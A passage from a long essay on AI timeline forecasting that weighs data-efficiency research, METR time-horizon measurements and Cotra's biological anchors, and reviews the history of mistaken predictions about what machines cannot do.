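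The human tester already knew what ladders and monsters are, which helped. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that nothing in it looked familiar, and people took around 20 minutes to finish it instead of about two. EfficientZero started without such knowledge, which makes its result more impressive. The result is good evidence against the claim that decades of work on data efficiency had failed. But Atari players see a score and can start again after every mistake, unlike someone commanding an army.

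The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. The first winning model could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85% of the time, roughly as often as Llama 2, a much larger model trained on two trillion tokens. It scored lower than Llama 2 on a broader test of language understanding, so 100 million words seems to be enough to learn most grammar but not everything else a model learns from text.

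In the 2024 competition, the entries that used more computation generally scored higher. Teams could also train on images along with text, but no entry that did so beat the organisers' baseline models. Seeing may still help children learn language, but no team found a way to make images help a network learn it.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked in 2025 how much a network could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. They trained on the same text many times, penalised large parameters much more heavily to stop the network from memorising it, and combined the predictions of several networks. They estimated that at its limit this method would match ordinary training on about five times as much text. That is a useful gain from one study, but it would reduce a 130,000-fold gap only to about 25,000-fold.

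Data efficiency has also improved slowly in ordinary training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, better text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

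A factor of 3.7 in six years is about 24% a year. If data efficiency improved at that rate, closing a 130,000-fold gap would take more than fifty years. Including the gain from better text would shorten this to about 19 years, but carefully chosen text does not help with skills that nobody has written about. These figures are rough because Patel and Han measured savings in computing, not data, and their models were millions of times cheaper to train than the largest ones. Researchers also had little reason to use less data while it was plentiful. Even so, the sceptics are probably right that gradual improvement will not make AI as data-efficient as people within five years.

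### Learning after deployment

Developers could let a released model keep learning as people do, but training it on new material can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in 2025 by teaching a model new facts. With ordinary training, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the few stored entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and the score fell by 11%.

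That year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried a different method. They had a model rewrite a passage as study notes and then train on the notes. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on new passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

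Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build machines that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls forgetting "totally curable". His best-known evidence concerns a different problem, that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In 2024 he and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th. The team largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units.

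These results suggest that engineers can reduce both problems, but they do not show that a model can get better at a job over several months, as a new employee does.

### The full sceptical case

The most confident sceptics put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. They think general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little new data, so even an enormous collection of slowly learned skills would not count. One of their examples of slow learning is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. By their count, it played 60,000 years of games against versions of itself. That is more than 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a professional would have had after playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35.

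StarCraft players also change their tactics. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because its regular opponents had learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. Sceptics think most jobs likewise require people to keep learning. They add that many skills leave few records to train on, since therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, and companies negotiate their largest deals in private.

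Several leading researchers share part of this view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models are dramatically worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. But neither view implies a long wait for human-level AI, and Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

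Sceptics can no longer ask, as they could in 2025, why language models have never produced a correct new idea in any field. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. An invented sceptic in Patel's 2023 essay had estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Developers never found that much text, but they made much of their progress by letting models practise on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which produces new training data without new human writing.

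This method does not work where nobody can check an answer quickly, so the sceptics' argument is strongest for jobs with few records and slow feedback. Kokotajlo included jobs of this kind in his good version of the argument.

### What slow learners can already do

The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

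P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra had expected much slower progress. In January, when the best model managed about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66.

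The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. So the progress from one hour to 27 hours was harder than the same number of doublings below 30 minutes.

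These results count against the claim that AI must learn as efficiently as people. A person who spends 27 hours on a programming task has to learn how an unfamiliar program works and what has already failed. A model can learn the same things without changing its parameters, from the text in its context, which is everything it can read at once. Many current models can read about a million tokens at once, roughly as many words as a person hears and reads in 23 days.

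Google gave an early demonstration of such learning in 2024. Given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, its Gemini 1.5 model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that in this kind of test nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of grammar, which a human student would also expect to learn from.

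METR's longest tasks are mostly about software, where data is plentiful. The sceptics' case is about other work, some of which METR has also tested. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sceptic would have predicted both results, though Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

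Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so horizons on real work would be only 18 months behind METR's if they grew as fast. But Naam found that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

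### Many copies of one learner

A company can also spread a model's inefficient training over many users. If 100 million people use a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is 360,000 tokens per user, about as much language as a person hears and reads in eight days.

Many copies of a model could also gather experience faster than one. Kokotajlo's good version of the argument assumes that a slow learner's skills will be out of date before it has enough practice. But if 10,000 copies did the same job and developers combined what the copies learned, the model would get 10,000 days of experience every day. A learner a thousand times less efficient than a person could then keep up with changes in the job. Pooling experience this way would work for customer service or routine legal work. It would help much less with leading an army, because there are few wars to learn from, or with a company's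 private methods, which its owners may not want to share.

AI research suits slow learners, since a model can run many small experiments and see the results quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR found that AI abilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

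If that estimate is roughly right, AI that learns inefficiently could help find a more efficient way to learn, and progress from 2019 to 2025 would be a poor guide to the next few years. Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Both forecasts depend on models getting better at choosing what to research, and METR's results on designing tests are a reason for doubt.

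### A result that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the sceptics' argument by giving people and AI the same new job for a year. The job should depend on skills that have left few public records, and its rules should change during the year. Both would get the same documents, supervisor and number of attempts. Independent judges would score their work every month without knowing who had done it. The AI would probably start ahead because it has read more, so the rate of improvement would matter more than the first month's scores.

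If the AI improved as fast as the people, engineers would have achieved human data efficiency. If it improved more slowly but still did the work as well by the end of the year, that job would not require human data efficiency. The sceptics would be right if the AI fell behind in many such jobs and models trained with ten or a hundred times as much computing fell behind by nearly as much.

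## Using the brain to estimate dates

Some people who reject arguments from the brain's complexity still use the brain to argue for an early date for human-level AI. They estimate how much computing a brain does and work out when companies will be able to afford that much. A sceptic may reasonably ask why the brain's computing power should count as evidence if its complexity does not.

The brain's computing power is in one way better evidence than its complexity. Evolution would probably have produced a complex brain whether or not AI was easy to build. But the brain shows that a system with roughly its computing power can learn to do everything people do. In 1980 the best computers had far less computing power than a brain, which was a fair reason to expect a long wait. That reason no longer applies once computers match the brain, but the date remains uncertain because any program that engineers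 know how to write may need more computing power than a brain has.

### A lifetime of computing

Shorty, the optimist in Kokotajlo's dialogue, treats size and training time as the key variables for AI, and so expects human-level AI within a few years of the human-lifetime milestone. The usual calculation of the milestone takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the figure Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, and about a billion seconds (32 years) for a person to grow from a baby to their most productive age:

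10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most advanced of 2020, took about a tenth of the computation in a human lifetime. Google's PaLM took about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, according to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, so training runs had passed one human lifetime by the end of that year at the latest. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes. Larger runs may exist, since companies often keep these figures secret.

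The estimate of the brain affects the date less than one might expect. The last two rows of the table start from Grok 4, released in July 2025, and assume that training runs keep growing about fivefold a year.

| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | When a training run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10²² | By 2019 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | By 2022 |
| 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | By 2025 |
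| 10¹⁸, from the simulated neuron | 10²⁷ | About 2026 |
| 10²¹, Dettmers's estimate | 10³⁰ | About 2030 |

A millionfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power therefore changes the estimated date of the milestone by only about eight years, as long as the growth continues. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), some models had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by September 2025, but the largest known was still Grok 4.

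These totals leave out the other half of the milestone, the size of the network. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the largest network was a thousandth the size of the brain. If one parameter counts as one synapse, today's networks are still at least a hundred times smaller than the brain. Training them takes more computing than a brain does in a lifetime because they train on far more data.

Companies could afford to train a brain-sized network for a lifetime if they wanted to. Training takes about six operations per parameter at each step, so a network with 10¹⁴ parameters that took one step a second for a billion seconds of experience would need

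6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6×10²³ FLOP

That is about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Developers don't build such a network because it would probably learn badly with present methods. It would have one step of experience for every 100,000 parameters, while the largest Qwen3 model had about 150 tokens for each parameter. The data efficiency that people have and networks lack is therefore an implicit part of the milestone. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, and said he was open to the milestone being further off than it seemed.

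More than four years after PaLM, AI is not yet transformative. That delay is too short to refute Shorty, because aeroplanes took nine years after Langley's steam plant of 1894, and nine years after PaLM would be 2031. But the delay does show that a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2022.

### Cotra's six anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much. Cotra based the amount of computation on six quantities from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

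| Anchor | Computing needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | About 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Between the short and long horizons | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |

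The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

A horizon here is how much experience the network needs before it can learn from one training example. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning to run a company might have one of a year or more. For the network anchors Cotra used

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds and N is the number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters. Cotra took F to be about 10¹⁶. If N is ten trillion, the product of the three is 10³¹ FLOP for a horizon of 100 seconds and about 3×10³⁶ FLOP for a horizon of one year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

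For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, and that a typical one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, running at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second for a network already allows for engineers doing ten times worse than nature. She also raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. One reason was a brief comparison by Paul Christiano of human inventions with their natural counterparts. He found that the inventions were usually 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost. Cotra wrote that she chose the thousandfold increase "somewhat arbitrarily".

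David Schneider-Joseph later pointed out a flaw in this kind of correction, as Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Comparing kidneys with dialysis machines, or leaves with solar panels, would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it cannot measure how good AI methods were in 2020. The flaw is serious because Cotra assumed that better methods halve the computing needed every two to three years. A forecaster using this correction in 2000 would have expected the requirement to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2020, but repeating the correction in 2020 would have given the original number again.

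Cotra also used non-biological evidence to adjust her estimates. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, because DeepMind had used about that much computation on AlphaStar at a cost of roughly a million dollars. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of anything below 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and had little effect on most of the other anchors.

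Cotra then estimated how fast spending would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast methods would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, these estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When she released her work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many of her numbers were still unsettled. Replying to the post, Kokotajlo called her work the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared its framework to a climate model, but he thought the computing required was probably much lower than she had estimated.

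### Why the comparison may carry no information

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as a dialogue with earlier forecasters. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from the retina that a brain does 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted human-level AI by about 2010, after supercomputers reached that speed. Supercomputers had reached it by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

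Yudkowsky's main argument compares computation with energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that people take estimates based on the brain's computation seriously only because they know so little about how brains use it or how a future AI would. This ignorance, he says, doesn't make the brain's computation a guide to how much an AI would need.

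In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. As knowledge grows, the computing needed falls, and it could meet the rising supply well above or well below the brain's level of computing.

The comparison with watts goes too far, because extra computing produces better networks, while extra electricity does not make the same program more capable. But developers learned this from experiments on networks, which did not depend on brain measurements. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to using a brain measurement as a target.

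A defender of the anchors can treat them as a rough upper limit. If a very large network would work, somebody will build AI that way or first find a way that needs less compute. Yudkowsky replied that the very large network might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving a little beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond that level. This comparison is not quite fair to him, because he was describing the GPT design with the training methods of 2021, and developers have since added extensive training on problems with checkable answers. Even so, his doubt about large networks looks weaker now.

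Yudkowsky had also conflated the claim that the brain estimate is uninformative with the claim that Cotra's date is too late. If the estimate carries no information, it cannot show that her date is too late or that it is right. Yudkowsky accepted this in the dialogue, saying that the estimate gives very little information about dates and that he had other reasons for believing hers were too late.

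### Why Cotra's date was probably too late

By 2026 a median of 2052 was well outside the usual range of forecasts, and in 2022 Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), published in February, Alexander looked for the mistake. He relied on a 2025 study by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI data.

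The important quantity is effective computing power, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the methods of the day use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold:

expected: 2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.6

actual: 3.6 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7

In each line, the first number is the yearly growth in computing and the second is the yearly gain from better methods, or algorithmic progress. Over five years, 3.6-fold yearly growth multiplies effective computing by about 600, and 10.7-fold yearly growth multiplies it by about 140,000. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 65 in that 230-fold difference, and extra computing for a factor of about 3.5.

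Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, a network needed 44 times less computing to match the best result of 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in the 2020 study.

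The total growth is better established than Alexander's division of it. His figure of 3.6 for computing is based partly on companies' plans for the next few years, while Epoch AI's figure for the largest training runs since 2020 is about five. Patel and Han's experiments on small models imply that better methods and better text together gave only about 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying 5 by 1.9 gives 9.5, close to Alexander's total. On those numbers, extra computing would explain more of the error than algorithms would, but the error still would not come from the estimates of the brain.

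When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had criticised Cotra's model for using single numbers for important rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more probability.

### Did the anchors matter?

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who used only the medium-horizon network would have reached nearly the same date. He argues that the speed of growth mattered much more than the exact target, because the target was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

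A simple calculation supports only part of this. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assuming constant growth, effective computing power reaches each target in about these years:

| Computing needed (FLOP) | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷, the lifetime anchor | 2027 | 2024 |
| 10³¹, a short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | 2042 | 2032 |
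| 10⁴¹, the evolution anchor | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the left-hand column suggests, because she did not expect spending to grow at the same rate for ever. The table still shows how much different errors matter. A tenfold error about the brain's speed changes the training estimate for a network about a hundredfold, since a larger network also needs more data, and moves the date by about two to four years. But someone who relied on the lifetime anchor alone would have expected transformative AI eight to fifteen years earlier than someone who relied on 10³⁵. These extremes offset each other in Cotra's forecast because she put most of her weight between them, based on her judgement about how networks learn rather than a measurement of the brain.

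Cotra was right to give the lifetime anchor little weight. At the actual rate of growth, effective computing passed 10²⁷ in about 2024 without producing transformative AI. METR's time horizons concern the tasks that finished models can do, while Cotra's concern the examples a model learns from. So the fact that AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds doesn't rule out the short-horizon anchor, though Alexander thinks it does. A short horizon is in fact more plausible now that models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can complete day-long programming tasks. But many of these models have also practised on longer problems, which may account for some of their success.

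A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong that month argued that he had judged the method too favorably. Averaging several estimates reduces random errors, but it does not help if the method behind them is unrelated to the answer. The reply cites the worms in the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem, since their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. It also credits Yudkowsky with expecting the kind of change that came in 2024, when developers found that letting a model reason for longer before answering could improve its results without a larger training run. Alexander regards that change as too small to explain Cotra's error. Longer reasoning made AI more useful sooner than training alone would have, but it uses more computation for every answer, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training.

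The criticism of averaging is sound, and Alexander's evidence does not refute it. Most of what Cotra got right, such as the importance of scale and the boom in data centres, came from studying trends in computing. Cotra based the target on the brain, and nobody can check it until transformative AI arrives. Alexander writes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with what forecasters now believe is much weaker evidence than agreement with events, especially since some forecasters formed their views using Cotra's model.

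We could learn within about a decade how accurate the six anchors are. If transformative AI arrives around 2030 through methods developed from today's, the middle anchors will look like good guesses, though one success could also be luck. If effective computing power passes 10⁴¹ FLOP and transformative AI still has not arrived, all six will have been too low.

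## The record of claims about what machines cannot do

Moravec and Cotra both used the brain to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec's date was too early, and Cotra's was probably too late. People who doubted what machines could do have also been wrong at times, and those who expect AI soon often quote them against today's sceptics. Some of the most popular quotations have no known source. Of the speakers whose quotations can be traced, only a few reasoned from complexity, mystery or efficiency, and only their mistakes are relevant to the argument from the brain.

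### Flying machines

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that nobody could build an aircraft to carry even one man without discovering a new metal or a new force. His main reason was that weight grows faster than wing area as a machine gets larger, the scaling rule that later caused problems for Langley. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly best, and he expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

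Newcomb went further in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's first failure, in an article later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and that the proof was about as complete as a proof of any physical fact could be. The Wrights flew eight weeks later with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet, and they did not fly a long distance until October 1905, when Wilbur flew 24 miles.

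The scaling rule is correct, but it compares two machines of the same design. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew. Newcomb accepted this but still thought the problem might be insurmountable. He also believed that an aeroplane would drop as soon as its engine stopped, although Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glider flights before his death in 1896.

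One of Newcomb's lesser reasons closely resembles the argument from the brain. A bird's muscles respond instantly to its nerves. Newcomb wrote that "we cannot have muscles or nerves for our flying-machine" and saw no sign that this would change. He was right that engineers had nothing like muscle, but aeroplanes did not need it.

Newcomb's reputation made the mistake last longer. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, nearly everyone in the United States doubted the first reports of the Wrights' flights, partly because important scientists had already argued that such flights were impossible.

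The New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published on 9 October 1903, used evolution to estimate how long it would take to build a working flying machine. It mocked Langley's failure and observed that birds had needed a great many generations to develop the right muscles. It supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take 1,000 years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings 10,000. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics, working with lifeless material that could not try to improve itself, might need one million to ten million years.

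The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the 1903 New York Times editorial appeared. The editorial was partly a joke, but it used the same reasoning that sceptics apply to the brain, that engineers will need a long time because evolution did. It multiplied evolution's time by 1,000 without giving a reason for that number. It also underestimated evolution's time, since flight in birds took millions of years to evolve. Multiplying the correct figure by 1,000 would have predicted a wait of billions of years.

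In a letter of 8 December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of aerial navigation except ballooning. In a newspaper interview in April 1902, he said that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. He was wrong, but he gave no reason in the letter, so his mistake cannot discredit any particular argument. He also supposedly said that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". The University of St Andrews includes that remark in its collection of his sayings and dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source in those words.

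### Translation, chess and Go

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing responded to claims that machines might do many things but would never learn from experience, use words properly, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. Those who made these claims seldom supported them. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He thought many of these limits came from the very small memories of most machines.

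Turing also noticed that describing how a machine might perform a supposedly impossible task rarely impressed anyone, because people thought the method too mechanical to count. Nothing a machine did could therefore disprove some objections. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Chatbots now write sonnets on request, but testing whether they do so because of emotions they feel is as hard as it was then.

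In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a testable claim when he published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In his example, a child finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to know such things, an idea he considered too far-fetched to discuss.

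He was right about the methods of his day, which relied on dictionaries and rules of grammar. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, recounts that a US advisory committee found in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then stopped funding the work. Bar-Hillel was also right that translation needs general knowledge, but he did not foresee that a network could learn much of it by predicting text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia. By 2020 networks could score over 90% on a test of sentences that, like his, are ambiguous without such knowledge, and today's chatbots easily interpret his sentence about the toy box.

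Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the most substantial early critic of AI, and guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus argued that people don't think by following rules. A chess master, for example, notices a weak spot on the board without checking every move, and nobody could write down how. This is an argument from mystery, because it depends on an unexplained human ability.

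Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program yet played even amateur chess, and he mentioned one that had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. He did not say that a computer could never play good chess, though people often claim he did. His assessment was fair, but it was soon out of date. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat Dreyfus himself. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had described fairly well how people play, but his description did not show what a machine needed to win.

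Dreyfus's broader criticism held up better, because it correctly identified a limit of one method. Programs built from hand-written rules never achieved common sense, and the field made much faster progress after it turned to networks that learn from examples.

Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that any program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He reasoned that the highest level of chess draws on everything else a mind can do. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with none of those other abilities. Its win is also a warning for optimists, because it shows that a system can reach the top at one intellectual task and be useless at others.

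After Kasparov's defeat, some people turned to Go, in which a player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in July 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. He pointed out, correctly, that an intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than 19 years later, with networks that had learned to recognise promising moves. Even Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, had guessed in 2014 that it would take another ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

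### Mathematics

AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an important unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026 and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

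A few people had expected something like this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems with answers a computer can check, has a similar history. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had seen some of the hardest ones and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years, partly because there were so few relevant papers for a model to learn from, which is an argument from data efficiency. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

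Tao was right that there were few papers on each topic, but models learned general methods from practice on other problems and applied them to topics with hardly any literature. Anyone who predicts a delay because data is scarce has to explain why skills from better-documented work will not carry over. Such an explanation may well exist for running an army or a company, where answers are harder to check.

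### Claims that still stand

The claims that have held up best concern hands. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, including that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. In September 2025 he explained his reasoning more fully. Companies were training humanoid robots on videos of people at work, but a video does not record what the person feels, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Engineers have long recorded sound and images but have almost no experience recording touch. His argument relies on both complexity and a shortage of data, and the prediction could still prove wrong in the about three years that remain before 2030.

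Some experts have already been too optimistic about robots. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that began in 2016, the median forecast was that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey and counted laundry among the tasks AI had still not managed. Several companies have since shown robots that can fold clothes, but only slowly.

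Brooks's claim concerns physical work, so it matters less for human-level AI than for robots. Claims that machines cannot do intellectual work have also survived, but mainly because it is too early for them to have been refuted. Van Rooij and colleagues allowed several decades for their claim about human-like AI, and Landgrebe and Smith set no date. Most of their critics also expected the first two or four years to pass without human-level AI.

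Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he reports that this cautious forecast was correct.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have made mistakes at least as large. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true.

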